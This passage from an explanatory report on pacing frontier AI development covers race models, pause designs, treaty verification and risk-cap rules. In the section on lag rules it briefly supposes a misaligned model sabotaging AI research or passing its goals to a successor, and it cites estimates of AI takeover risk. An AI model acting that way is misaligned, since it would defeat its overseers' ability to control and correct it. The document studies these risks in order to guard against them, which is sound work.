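Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little each time, partly because experts disagreed about what the results meant. An automatic response could also be wrong for circumstances that nobody foresaw. But a promise to reconsider is easy to evade. A reasonable compromise would be for the trigger to pause further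 advances for a short, fixed time while officials decide what to do, so that AI development doesn't continue simply because they haven't decided.

### An adaptive speed limit

A regulator may also not know what a company has learned about its own technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for a rule that protects society however the company learns. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and society gains more from a good one or loses more from a bad one as it grows. The company decides in each period how far to scale it up and can never scale it back. Both the company and the regulator learn about the technology as it is used and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it receives a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

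The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, then makes that path the company's cap. The company may not exceed the cap and pays no tax below it. The cap for each period depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

Suppose the next expansion would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 30 if it is bad. Society should go ahead if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. A company that counts the whole gain but only a third of the loss would go ahead if the chance is below 50 percent. If the regulator puts the chance at 20 percent, it permits the expansion. If the company then finds private evidence that raises the chance to 60 percent, it will stop voluntarily, as society would want. In this example, the company never stops when society would want it to continue, so its extra knowledge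 can only improve on the regulator's choice.

The main result is that the adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, however the company might learn and however much it might prefer risk. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee society more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. The adaptive speed limit always achieves at least that much on average.

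Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator would never want to replace. Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start, including ones that pay the company to grow towards the cap. But the regulator would later want to withdraw those payments, because a worried company would stop sooner without them. A rule that the regulator would not want to change is valuable when nobody trusts governments to keep promises that have become inconvenient.

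The guarantee does not cover uncertainty about the probability that the technology is bad. The regulator and the company start with the same probability, and the cap depends on it. Regulators who start at 5 percent and 50 percent would set different caps, and the theorem gives no way to choose between them. The model also has only one company and assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which would not correct a company more cautious than society. In an extension, safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, and the result still holds if the regulator takes this into account. Gan examines a different unknown, the productivity of safety research, which limits what pacing rules can guarantee.

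Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since people learned a great deal from further scaling and it did not cause significant harm. The lack of harm is some evidence about how dangerous those models were, but taking a risk can be unwise even if it turns out well. Under their own rule, whether a pause was justified would depend on what the regulator knew at the time.

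### The precautionary principle

Many people would say that the right response to this much uncertainty is to be careful. The precautionary principle is an attempt to make that idea precise. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not determine which measures to take. A stronger version forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until someone proves it safe.

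The strong version can forbid every option. In the earlier survival example, the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, while the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Suppose the rule forbids any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of extinction. Launching within ten years carries a risk of at least 5 percent. Waiting much longer than that, or never launching, breaks the rule because the background risk alone exceeds 1 percent. Even the safest plan, launching after about 21 years, carries a total risk of roughly 2.5 percent.

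The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every side of a serious decision carries risks, and that the principle seems to give guidance only when people overlook some of them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) likewise treats regulation as both reducing risks and creating new harms. With superintelligence, people could overlook the risk of launching or the risk of waiting.

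Defenders of the principle have proposed narrower versions. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only under three conditions, taken from John Rawls: people lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes they could not accept. He adds that they should consider only realistic outcomes, so that far-fetched disasters do not determine the choice.

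Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on who is choosing, since a dying person loses far more by waiting than a healthy young person does. The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case, and a long wait that ends in nuclear war is not tolerable.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, requires precaution to be consistent and proportionate. A precaution is unacceptable if the standard of evidence that justifies it would also rule it out, and people should choose the acceptable precaution with the smallest drawbacks. Suppose a plausible mechanism for extinction is enough evidence to justify a precaution. A short pause with a fixed review date could pass this test, if people can keep existing systems under control while it lasts. A global ban that depends on permanent surveillance would have more trouble passing,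 because it creates a plausible route to lasting tyranny, which on many views is also a catastrophe. The ban's supporters would have to show that inspectors could enforce it with more limited powers.

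## How rivals change the safest path

The waiting times calculated so far apply only if one decision-maker controls the launch. In the earlier worked example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, and people now alive do best if the launch comes after 7.3 years, when the risk is 9.8 percent. Suppose a careless rival will be ready in a year and will launch at once with the full 50 percent risk. If the front-runner still waits 7.3 years, the rival launches first and everyone faces the 50 percent risk. If the front-runner launches just before the rival, the risk is 40 percent. The front-runner can't get the much lower risk of a longer wait on its own. Even with the earlier launch, the risk would be as low as 40 percent only if a successful launch stopped the rival's dangerous system from doing harm afterwards.

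### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

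If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s*·*e*. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s*·*e*/μ = 1/*n*, so

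s = μ/(e·n),

or full safety if that number exceeds 1.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ (delta) over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to accept a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so it does not try to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. Halving the enmity therefore doubles the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the second team to try to overtake it.

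The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column, except that adding teams can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent.

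In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Later work disputes this. *Information in risky technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages, and warns against relying too much on any one model, including its own. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Armstrong's model leaves out such mistakes because its uninformed teams have no false beliefs about who is ahead. Its teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond if a rival slows down.

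### Why companies join a race they would rather not have

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

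An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, while a catastrophe costs everyone *D*. If a firm stays out, its rival launches with risk *p*. If it joins, each firm has an even chance of winning, but the haste raises the risk to *p′*. Joining is better for the firm if

(1 − p′)/2 > (p′ − p) · D.

With *p* at 40 percent, *p′* at 50 percent and *D* at 2, staying out is worth −0.8 and joining is worth −0.75, so the firm joins. It does so even though winning is worth −0.5 on average and both firms would prefer that nobody build the system.

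*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that players may race as if the danger did not exist, however large the catastrophe. In the example, that happens when a firm's entry leaves the risk unchanged, because *p′* then equals *p* and *D* drops out of the comparison. If entry raises the risk from 40 to 50 percent, a loss *D* greater than 2.5 is enough to keep the firm out. Fear of disaster therefore restrains only players who think their own restraint would lower the risk. Doubting that is reasonable for the fifth company in a race but not for one of two leaders.

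Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting computing power could do harm. In an article from the policy school UChicago Harris (2026), they add that a firm that commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, if they believe the commitment. This contradicts the common assumption that rivals will always exploit one company's restraint. A cautious public project could have a similar effect.

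### When rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes such coordination fail.

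Their later paper has a more hopeful answer for some circumstances. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe, two companies can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a share of the fastest possible development. Catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety, and it ends both companies' profits. A company's own development at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at rate β. If the hazard *h* is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two limits:

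(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower limit, the companies race, and none of the equilibria the economists mainly study keeps them at a safe pace permanently. Between the limits, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, because each company will do what it expects the other to do. Above the upper limit, endless racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

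Suppose that α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and *g* is one half. The limits are then hazards of 0.10 and 0.20 a year. At a hazard of 0.09, the companies race because they count only their lost profits, even though the resulting 59 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years is far too high for society. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research would also help, because a company that stays within the safe limit would then give up less growth.

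Pacing is harder when companies can hide their models, because a company that develops a system internally can build up a lead before its rival learns of it and responds. With the same figures and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, the economists' formula shows that pacing can continue despite a delay of up to about three years at a hazard of 0.15, but only about six months at 0.11. *Racing to the Precipice* treats knowledge of rivals as a danger, whereas here it makes cooperation possible, because companies can respond to what they see.

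*Racing to Ruin* considers a different danger, a step hazard that comes from advancing the technology. A company that stops can never restart. When companies see each other stop immediately, the race ends at a definite level of technology. When news of a stop travels too slowly, endless racing becomes stable and catastrophe is certain. Trust also matters, because a rival might be a type that never stops. In the paper's numerical example, if news takes two units of time on average to arrive, endless racing is the only equilibrium when a company sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. Above about 17 percent, endless racing between rational companies becomes unlikely as trust grows. These thresholds are low because the example's hazard is extreme.

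Better monitoring can make matters worse before it helps. If companies can see fairly quickly whether a rival has stopped, each may prefer to wait until the other stops, so a plan to stop together fails. Only much faster monitoring makes it worthwhile to stop first. A partly built inspection system might therefore do less than its supporters hope if the governments involved barely trust each other.

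Economists disagree about whether countries face this kind of coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

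### How much time a lead buys

A *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. In the 2026 estimates mentioned earlier, the AI Futures Project put the leading country four to eight months ahead. Amodei said that American companies seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months and are usually only a few months apart from one another.

The table shows how low a front-runner could bring the risk by using its whole lead for safety work. It assumes the system already exists and starts with a 50 percent risk. The middle column assumes the risk falls by a steady 20 percent a year, and the last assumes the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once researchers can study the finished system.

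| Lead | Steady safety progress | Early burst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 months | 46% | 35% |
| 8 months | 43% | 31% |
| 12 months | 40% | 28% |

At the steady rate, even the longest of these leads adds little safety. With a burst, most of the gain comes in the first four months, and Bostrom's best pause for a 50 percent risk is 1.3 years, only slightly longer than the largest estimated lead. Both the case for relying on a lead and the case for pausing late therefore depend on this burst, which has not been measured.

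The estimates of the lead could also be wrong. Comparisons of released models miss the models that each side keeps for internal use. A thief who copied a model could erase the lead almost immediately. And if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months represents a larger gap in capability. A front-runner that underestimates its lead will give up safety work it had time to do, while one that overestimates its lead may lose the race before it finishes its safety work.

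### Three forms of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause: a front-runner using up its lead, a national moratorium and an international prohibition. They differ mainly in how many parties must agree and how long they can last.

| Form | Who must agree | How long it can last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runner uses up its lead | One company | Until the next company catches up, perhaps a few months | Rivals carry on |
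| National moratorium | One government | Until the next country catches up, perhaps four to 12 months | Foreign rivals carry on |
| International prohibition | Every country able to build the system | As long as the parties comply | Cheating; powerful enforcement bodies |

A front-runner can pause at the most useful moment, when the finished system exists, without anyone's permission or a new enforcement agency. But its own executives decide when the pause ends, with a competitor close behind. A national moratorium removes the race between domestic companies, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. It also at least doubles the available time if the estimates are roughly right. Waiting 7.3 years, or the 21 years that suit humanity's survival in the same example, requires an agreement that includes every serious competitor.

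### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. The table groups them by mechanism and compares them with past experience.

| Mechanism | What could happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Displacement** | Work moves to less careful companies or less cooperative countries | Models of one-sided pauses predict it, but largely because they assume that rivals carry on |
| **Secrecy** | Parties to an agreement cheat, or accuse one another of cheating | The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly developed them for about 20 years |
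| **Militarization** | Armed forces take over exempt work; talk of a pause draws attention to AI's strategic value | The Soviet program is a partial precedent; for AI this is mostly conjecture |
| **Discredit** | A pointless pause or an unfulfilled warning makes people ignore later ones | Mixed: governments ignored the 2023 call for a pause, yet 1,386 company employees signed the 2026 statement on pacing |
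| **Permanence** | A short moratorium turns into a lasting ban | Mixed: a US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was still in force after 50 years, but scientists ended a 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering within a year |
| **Enforcement powers** | Governments build a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose | No close precedent; the danger depends on what inspectors may do |

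The historical evidence is clearest for secrecy. A treaty without inspections can leave honest parties worse off than they realize, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. The evidence for permanence suggests that the terms of a pause matter. The scientists who paused their genetic experiments had planned a conference to decide what to do next.

Bostrom also worries that badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", adding paperwork and slowing useful applications without reducing the danger. A pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over limited resources. It could also polarize opinion, with radical campaigners on one side and AI companies uniting on the other. He acknowledges that even failed campaigns could help, since governments might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

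### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors verifying an international slowdown would probably begin with chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and track who owns them. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because they draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and need heavy cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

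Training runs are harder to check. From outside, a data center that trains a new model can look much like one that serves customers. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, perhaps from tamper-resistant devices inside the building, and companies would want assurances that these devices did not leak trade secrets. A developer could also split a run across several sites or label it as other work.

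Better algorithms would make violations even harder to detect. If they halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a forbidden system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,100 after five years, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs would gradually stop working. Inspectors could also miss work at military sites, chips that companies bought before the agreement, and research that existing AI models carry out internally.

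A ban is simpler to verify than pacing in one respect, because any large training run violates it. Pacing allows some runs, so inspectors have to judge how capable the resulting models are before anyone releases them, and quickly enough for the other side to respond. On the figures used earlier, that could mean within months.

### Positions on a joint slowdown

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think unilateral restraint is not enough because they expect everyone to die no matter who builds superintelligence. According to Bostrom, they seem to favor building it after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence could help humanity build it safely.

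If every government accepted the high estimate of risk behind the treaty, the treaty would be much easier to keep. In the two-firm example, the possible gain from joining the race is (1 − *p′*)/2, which falls to zero when catastrophe is certain. But some governments will think the risk is only 5 percent, and the ban gives them a chance to win while others hold back. The treaty would therefore need either very good evidence of danger or very good inspections. Inspectors would have the most trouble checking compliance with its ban on algorithms.

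Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, and prefers a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him in September 2026. They also cite critics who think government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. That concern is reasonable, since a speed limit that keeps new companies from catching up would benefit the leaders. But Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can also want common rules because they reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety.

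President Trump has rejected a slowdown and promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The usual argument for this position is that China would press ahead. Chinese critics have called pacing a Cold War tactic. Their suspicion is understandable, because American supporters of pacing also warn against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and China could take this as a request to slow down and stay behind. Arguments that a rival's success would be a disaster raise what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity and leave the leader less room for caution.

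The United States and China are nevertheless talking. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a further exchange is planned by November. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it would not by itself show either government how capable the other country's unreleased models are, and without knowing that, neither could tell whether the other had slowed down.

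## Pacing rules and what they can guarantee

A government that wants to slow its AI companies needs a rule that inspectors can check. Supporters of pacing usually promise that such a rule will keep the danger below some limit without delaying development so long that a rival takes the lead. Whether one rule can do both depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

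### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* came out in August 2026, a week after company employees asked for tools to slow development. It describes four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The group spent most of a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

| Rule | Example | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
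| **Pause** | All computing power serves customers until the pause ends | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| **Minimum shares** | At least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | What the computing power does, and whether companies publish the safety research |
| **Lag** | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models take part in AI research |
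| **Risk cap** | No company may create more than a 1 percent existential risk per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The pause is the easiest rule to enforce, because a company whose chips all serve customers cannot train a frontier model. It could still prepare training data beforehand and make existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

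Minimum shares let companies keep earning money and leave 5 percent of computing power for capability research. But much research improves both safety and capability, so a regulator could rarely tell which kind a project was. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then pay for all of that research and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real systems. The customer share also has a loophole, since a customer could use a model to generate training data and sell it back to the company. Companies would have to agree not to buy such data or train on what their customers do.

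A lag mainly slows recursive self-improvement. Its effect is largest if AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt this will happen have little reason to oppose the rule. A lag also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be best because it limits the danger directly. A company could comply by using a safer but less efficient algorithm, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, without slowing all its other work. The group's cap of 1 percent a month per company comes from a worked example in which careful regulation reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is roughly that monthly rate for three companies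 over 18 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group admits that its cap is enormously high, but thinks companies might still find it extremely hard to meet.

A risk cap is also the easiest rule to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased, whereas records of computing power would show whether a company had broken a minimum share. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project would start with the simplest rule and work towards the risk cap, with either minimum shares or a lag in between. It would test milder versions now and begin strict pacing at about the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030.

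### The safety research that a risk cap requires

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government can promise both a cap on monthly danger and a limit on delay. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, *F*, rises from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of control is

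[h(F) + k(F)·F′] · e^(−S).

Here *h*(*F*) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability *F* in use. *k*(*F*) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *F′* is the number of units gained per month, so *k*(*F*)·*F′* is the step hazard per month. Both hazards are what they would be without safety research. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so the hazard halves each time *S* grows by ln 2.

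How fast *S* grows depends on the share of computing power spent on safety research and on how productive that research is, which is unknown. Gan fits the productivity to the AI Futures Project's worked example by assuming that the fall from 75 to 40 percent results from a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power. Under that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan also gives results for other productivities, expressed as multiples of this fitted value. The inputs are therefore one group's judgments, and the link between the pause and the fall to 40 percent is Gan's own assumption.

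The cap in his scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each. At full speed, which takes 18 months, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 and passes the cap after 13 months. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Delay is limited to 12 months at every level of capability, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The company therefore has at most 30 months in total.

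The most important result needs only the final model. Without safety research, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap. To bring it under the cap, safety knowledge must reach at least

S = ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

or 5.8 halvings. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, that research would have 20 times its usual computing power but would go only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving would take 2.9 months, so 5.8 of them would take 17.2 months. This fits within the 30 months available. But at half the productivity it would take twice as long, and below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value it would take more than 30 months. Below that level no rule can keep both promises, whatever the company does first. This test is generous, since it leaves no computing power for building the final model.

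At the threshold, which is 0.57 of the fitted productivity, a year of ordinary safety research removes about 45 percent of the hazard. The worked example in earlier sections assumed a fall of 20 percent a year, which corresponds to a productivity of roughly 0.22. At that rate, the company would need more than six years of doing nothing but safety research to meet the cap. A government that promises both this cap and a one-year limit on delay is therefore betting on very fast safety progress.

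People who think the full-speed risk is far below 75 percent face the same threshold if they want a proportionately stricter cap. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowered the cap to match, and got 0.57 each time. But the threshold depends on the rival, which he represents only by the fixed limit on delay. If the rival could catch up in six months, the company would have 24 months instead of 30, and the same calculation would put the threshold at 0.72.

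### Learning first, then developing

Gan also describes a plan, *learn-then-replay*, that does keep both promises if safety research is productive enough. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and capability stays constant. The company then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late.

The plan works because the company's computing power keeps growing, fourfold in a year. At full speed, capability research took half of the computing power. A year later, one-eighth supplies the same amount, so the other seven-eighths can go to safety research until development ends in month 30. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, the first year adds 1.96 to *S* and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total, 4.74, is exactly enough to keep the final step under the cap. This plan needs more than the 4.05 in the earlier test because advancing at full speed adds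 a step hazard as large as the state hazard.

Learn-then-replay therefore works at any productivity from 0.69 upward. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is an open question whether another rule could provide both guarantees. At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At 0.69, where research is less productive, the plan's risk is 8 percent and the risk at full speed is above 75 percent.

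Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years this way, and they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is small because the company has far more computing power and a much better model in the later years, so most of the five-year value comes then. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait 48 months and lose 43 percent.

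Better evidence about safety research would make the plan's losses to customers much smaller. If a government could rule out that safety research is less productive than the fitted value, it could let the company study safety for only 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8 percent.

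The plan is hard to imagine in practice. A company with no customers for two and a half years would have to persuade investors to keep paying to quadruple its computing power. Gan assumes that this growth continues and that the company obeys the rule. Inspectors would have to confirm that a year of "safety research" was not secretly improving the next model, a distinction the AI Futures Project tries to avoid having to draw. The plan also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of the safety knowledge were lost by the time the strongest models arrived, the plan would need a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the scenario's estimate.

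### When an early pause beats a late one

In this model, if the company continues after a short pause exactly as it would have done, the pause reduces the cumulative hazard, per month, by

m·A − w,

where *A* is the hazard still to come, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the monthly hazard of the current model. At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development goes on and turns negative in month 15.9, because the current model is by then very dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. At the very end, the state hazard alone is about 0.60 a month, which would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month of waiting.

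The table shows the best time for a 12-month pause in which the company moves the computing power it uses for capability work into safety research. The last two columns give the total risk of catastrophe, which is 75 percent with no pause.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
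|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points.

Bostrom's multiphase model favors a pause after the final system exists, and the AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with alignment. The disagreement with Gan comes from three assumptions. Bostrom assumes a burst of research at least 11 times as fast as before for a few months, while Gan considers only a threefold improvement. Bostrom also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so research done just before launch can still prevent all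 of it. In Gan's scenario, much of the danger has already passed by then. Finally, Bostrom's main version treats the finished system as harmless during the pause, while Gan's system is most dangerous at that point. A late pause is therefore the better choice if developers can contain the finished system and learn much more from it than from its predecessors, but nobody has yet shown that they can do either.

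A cap can also rule out pauses that would otherwise be worthwhile, since a pause cannot undo an earlier violation. For the technology in the last row of the table, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the scenario's cap. With a looser cap of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too little of the knowledge lasts until the final models, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the cap.

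Gan finds one case in which a pause helps even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power builds up during a year's pause at the start, so the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster, and the shorter exposure lowers the risk by almost five percentage points. This compute overhang helps only if step hazard rises no more than in proportion to speed. Even then, a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

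### Fixed shares and risk caps

Weak safety research makes development more dangerous under minimum shares and slower under a risk cap. With fixed shares, the speed of development depends on how much computing power goes to capability research, not on what safety researchers discover, so the government knows when each level of capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. Under a cap, the company must wait until the hazard is low enough, so the government knows the maximum monthly hazard but not how long development will take. Pollution policy involves the same choice, since a government can fix the price of polluting with a tax or the amount with a quota, but must let the other vary.

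The table compares the two in Gan's simulations. The fixed shares give 7.7 percent of computing power to capability research, 25 percent to safety and the rest to customers. He rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

| Productivity of safety research | Fixed shares: longest delay | Fixed shares: risk | Risk cap: longest delay | Risk cap: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
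| Fitted value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

A cap on risk can make catastrophe more likely than going at full speed, because a moderate hazard over several years can add up to more than a high hazard over a few months. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which means a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on the path's total hazard would prevent this, though it would be no easier to combine with a deadline.

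The comparison is unfair to caps because the simulated company goes at full speed until it reaches the cap, and only then slows down and does more safety research. A company that followed learn-then-replay would satisfy the same cap with a 2 percent risk at the fitted productivity. Starting safety research early matters most, and a monthly cap alone does not require it. The result also depends on the rescaling. If weaker research makes full speed more dangerous, the cap lowers the risk from 94 to 88 percent at half the fitted productivity, but still causes a 33-month delay.

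Fixed shares also raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, by about five percentage points, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. In that case, a lag on research models raises it by 17 points, because it slows development most near the end. Gan also tried ten versions of the safety technology in which research does work, adjusting each rule to use one year of delay. Minimum shares lowered the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points, while the cap's effect ranged from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74.

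Fixed shares of computing power also have a practical advantage, because a government can enforce them much more reliably than a cap on hazard. Inspectors can count chips and check what they are doing, but no instrument yet measures the hazard of losing control, so a cap limits only the assessors' estimate of it. If they estimate the hazard at half its true value, a company could meet the official cap while creating twice the permitted danger.

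### Who should give up the computing power

Extra computing power for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan uses the same model to compare the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If it comes from customers, every new capability still arrives on time, so the rule gives a rival no advantage.

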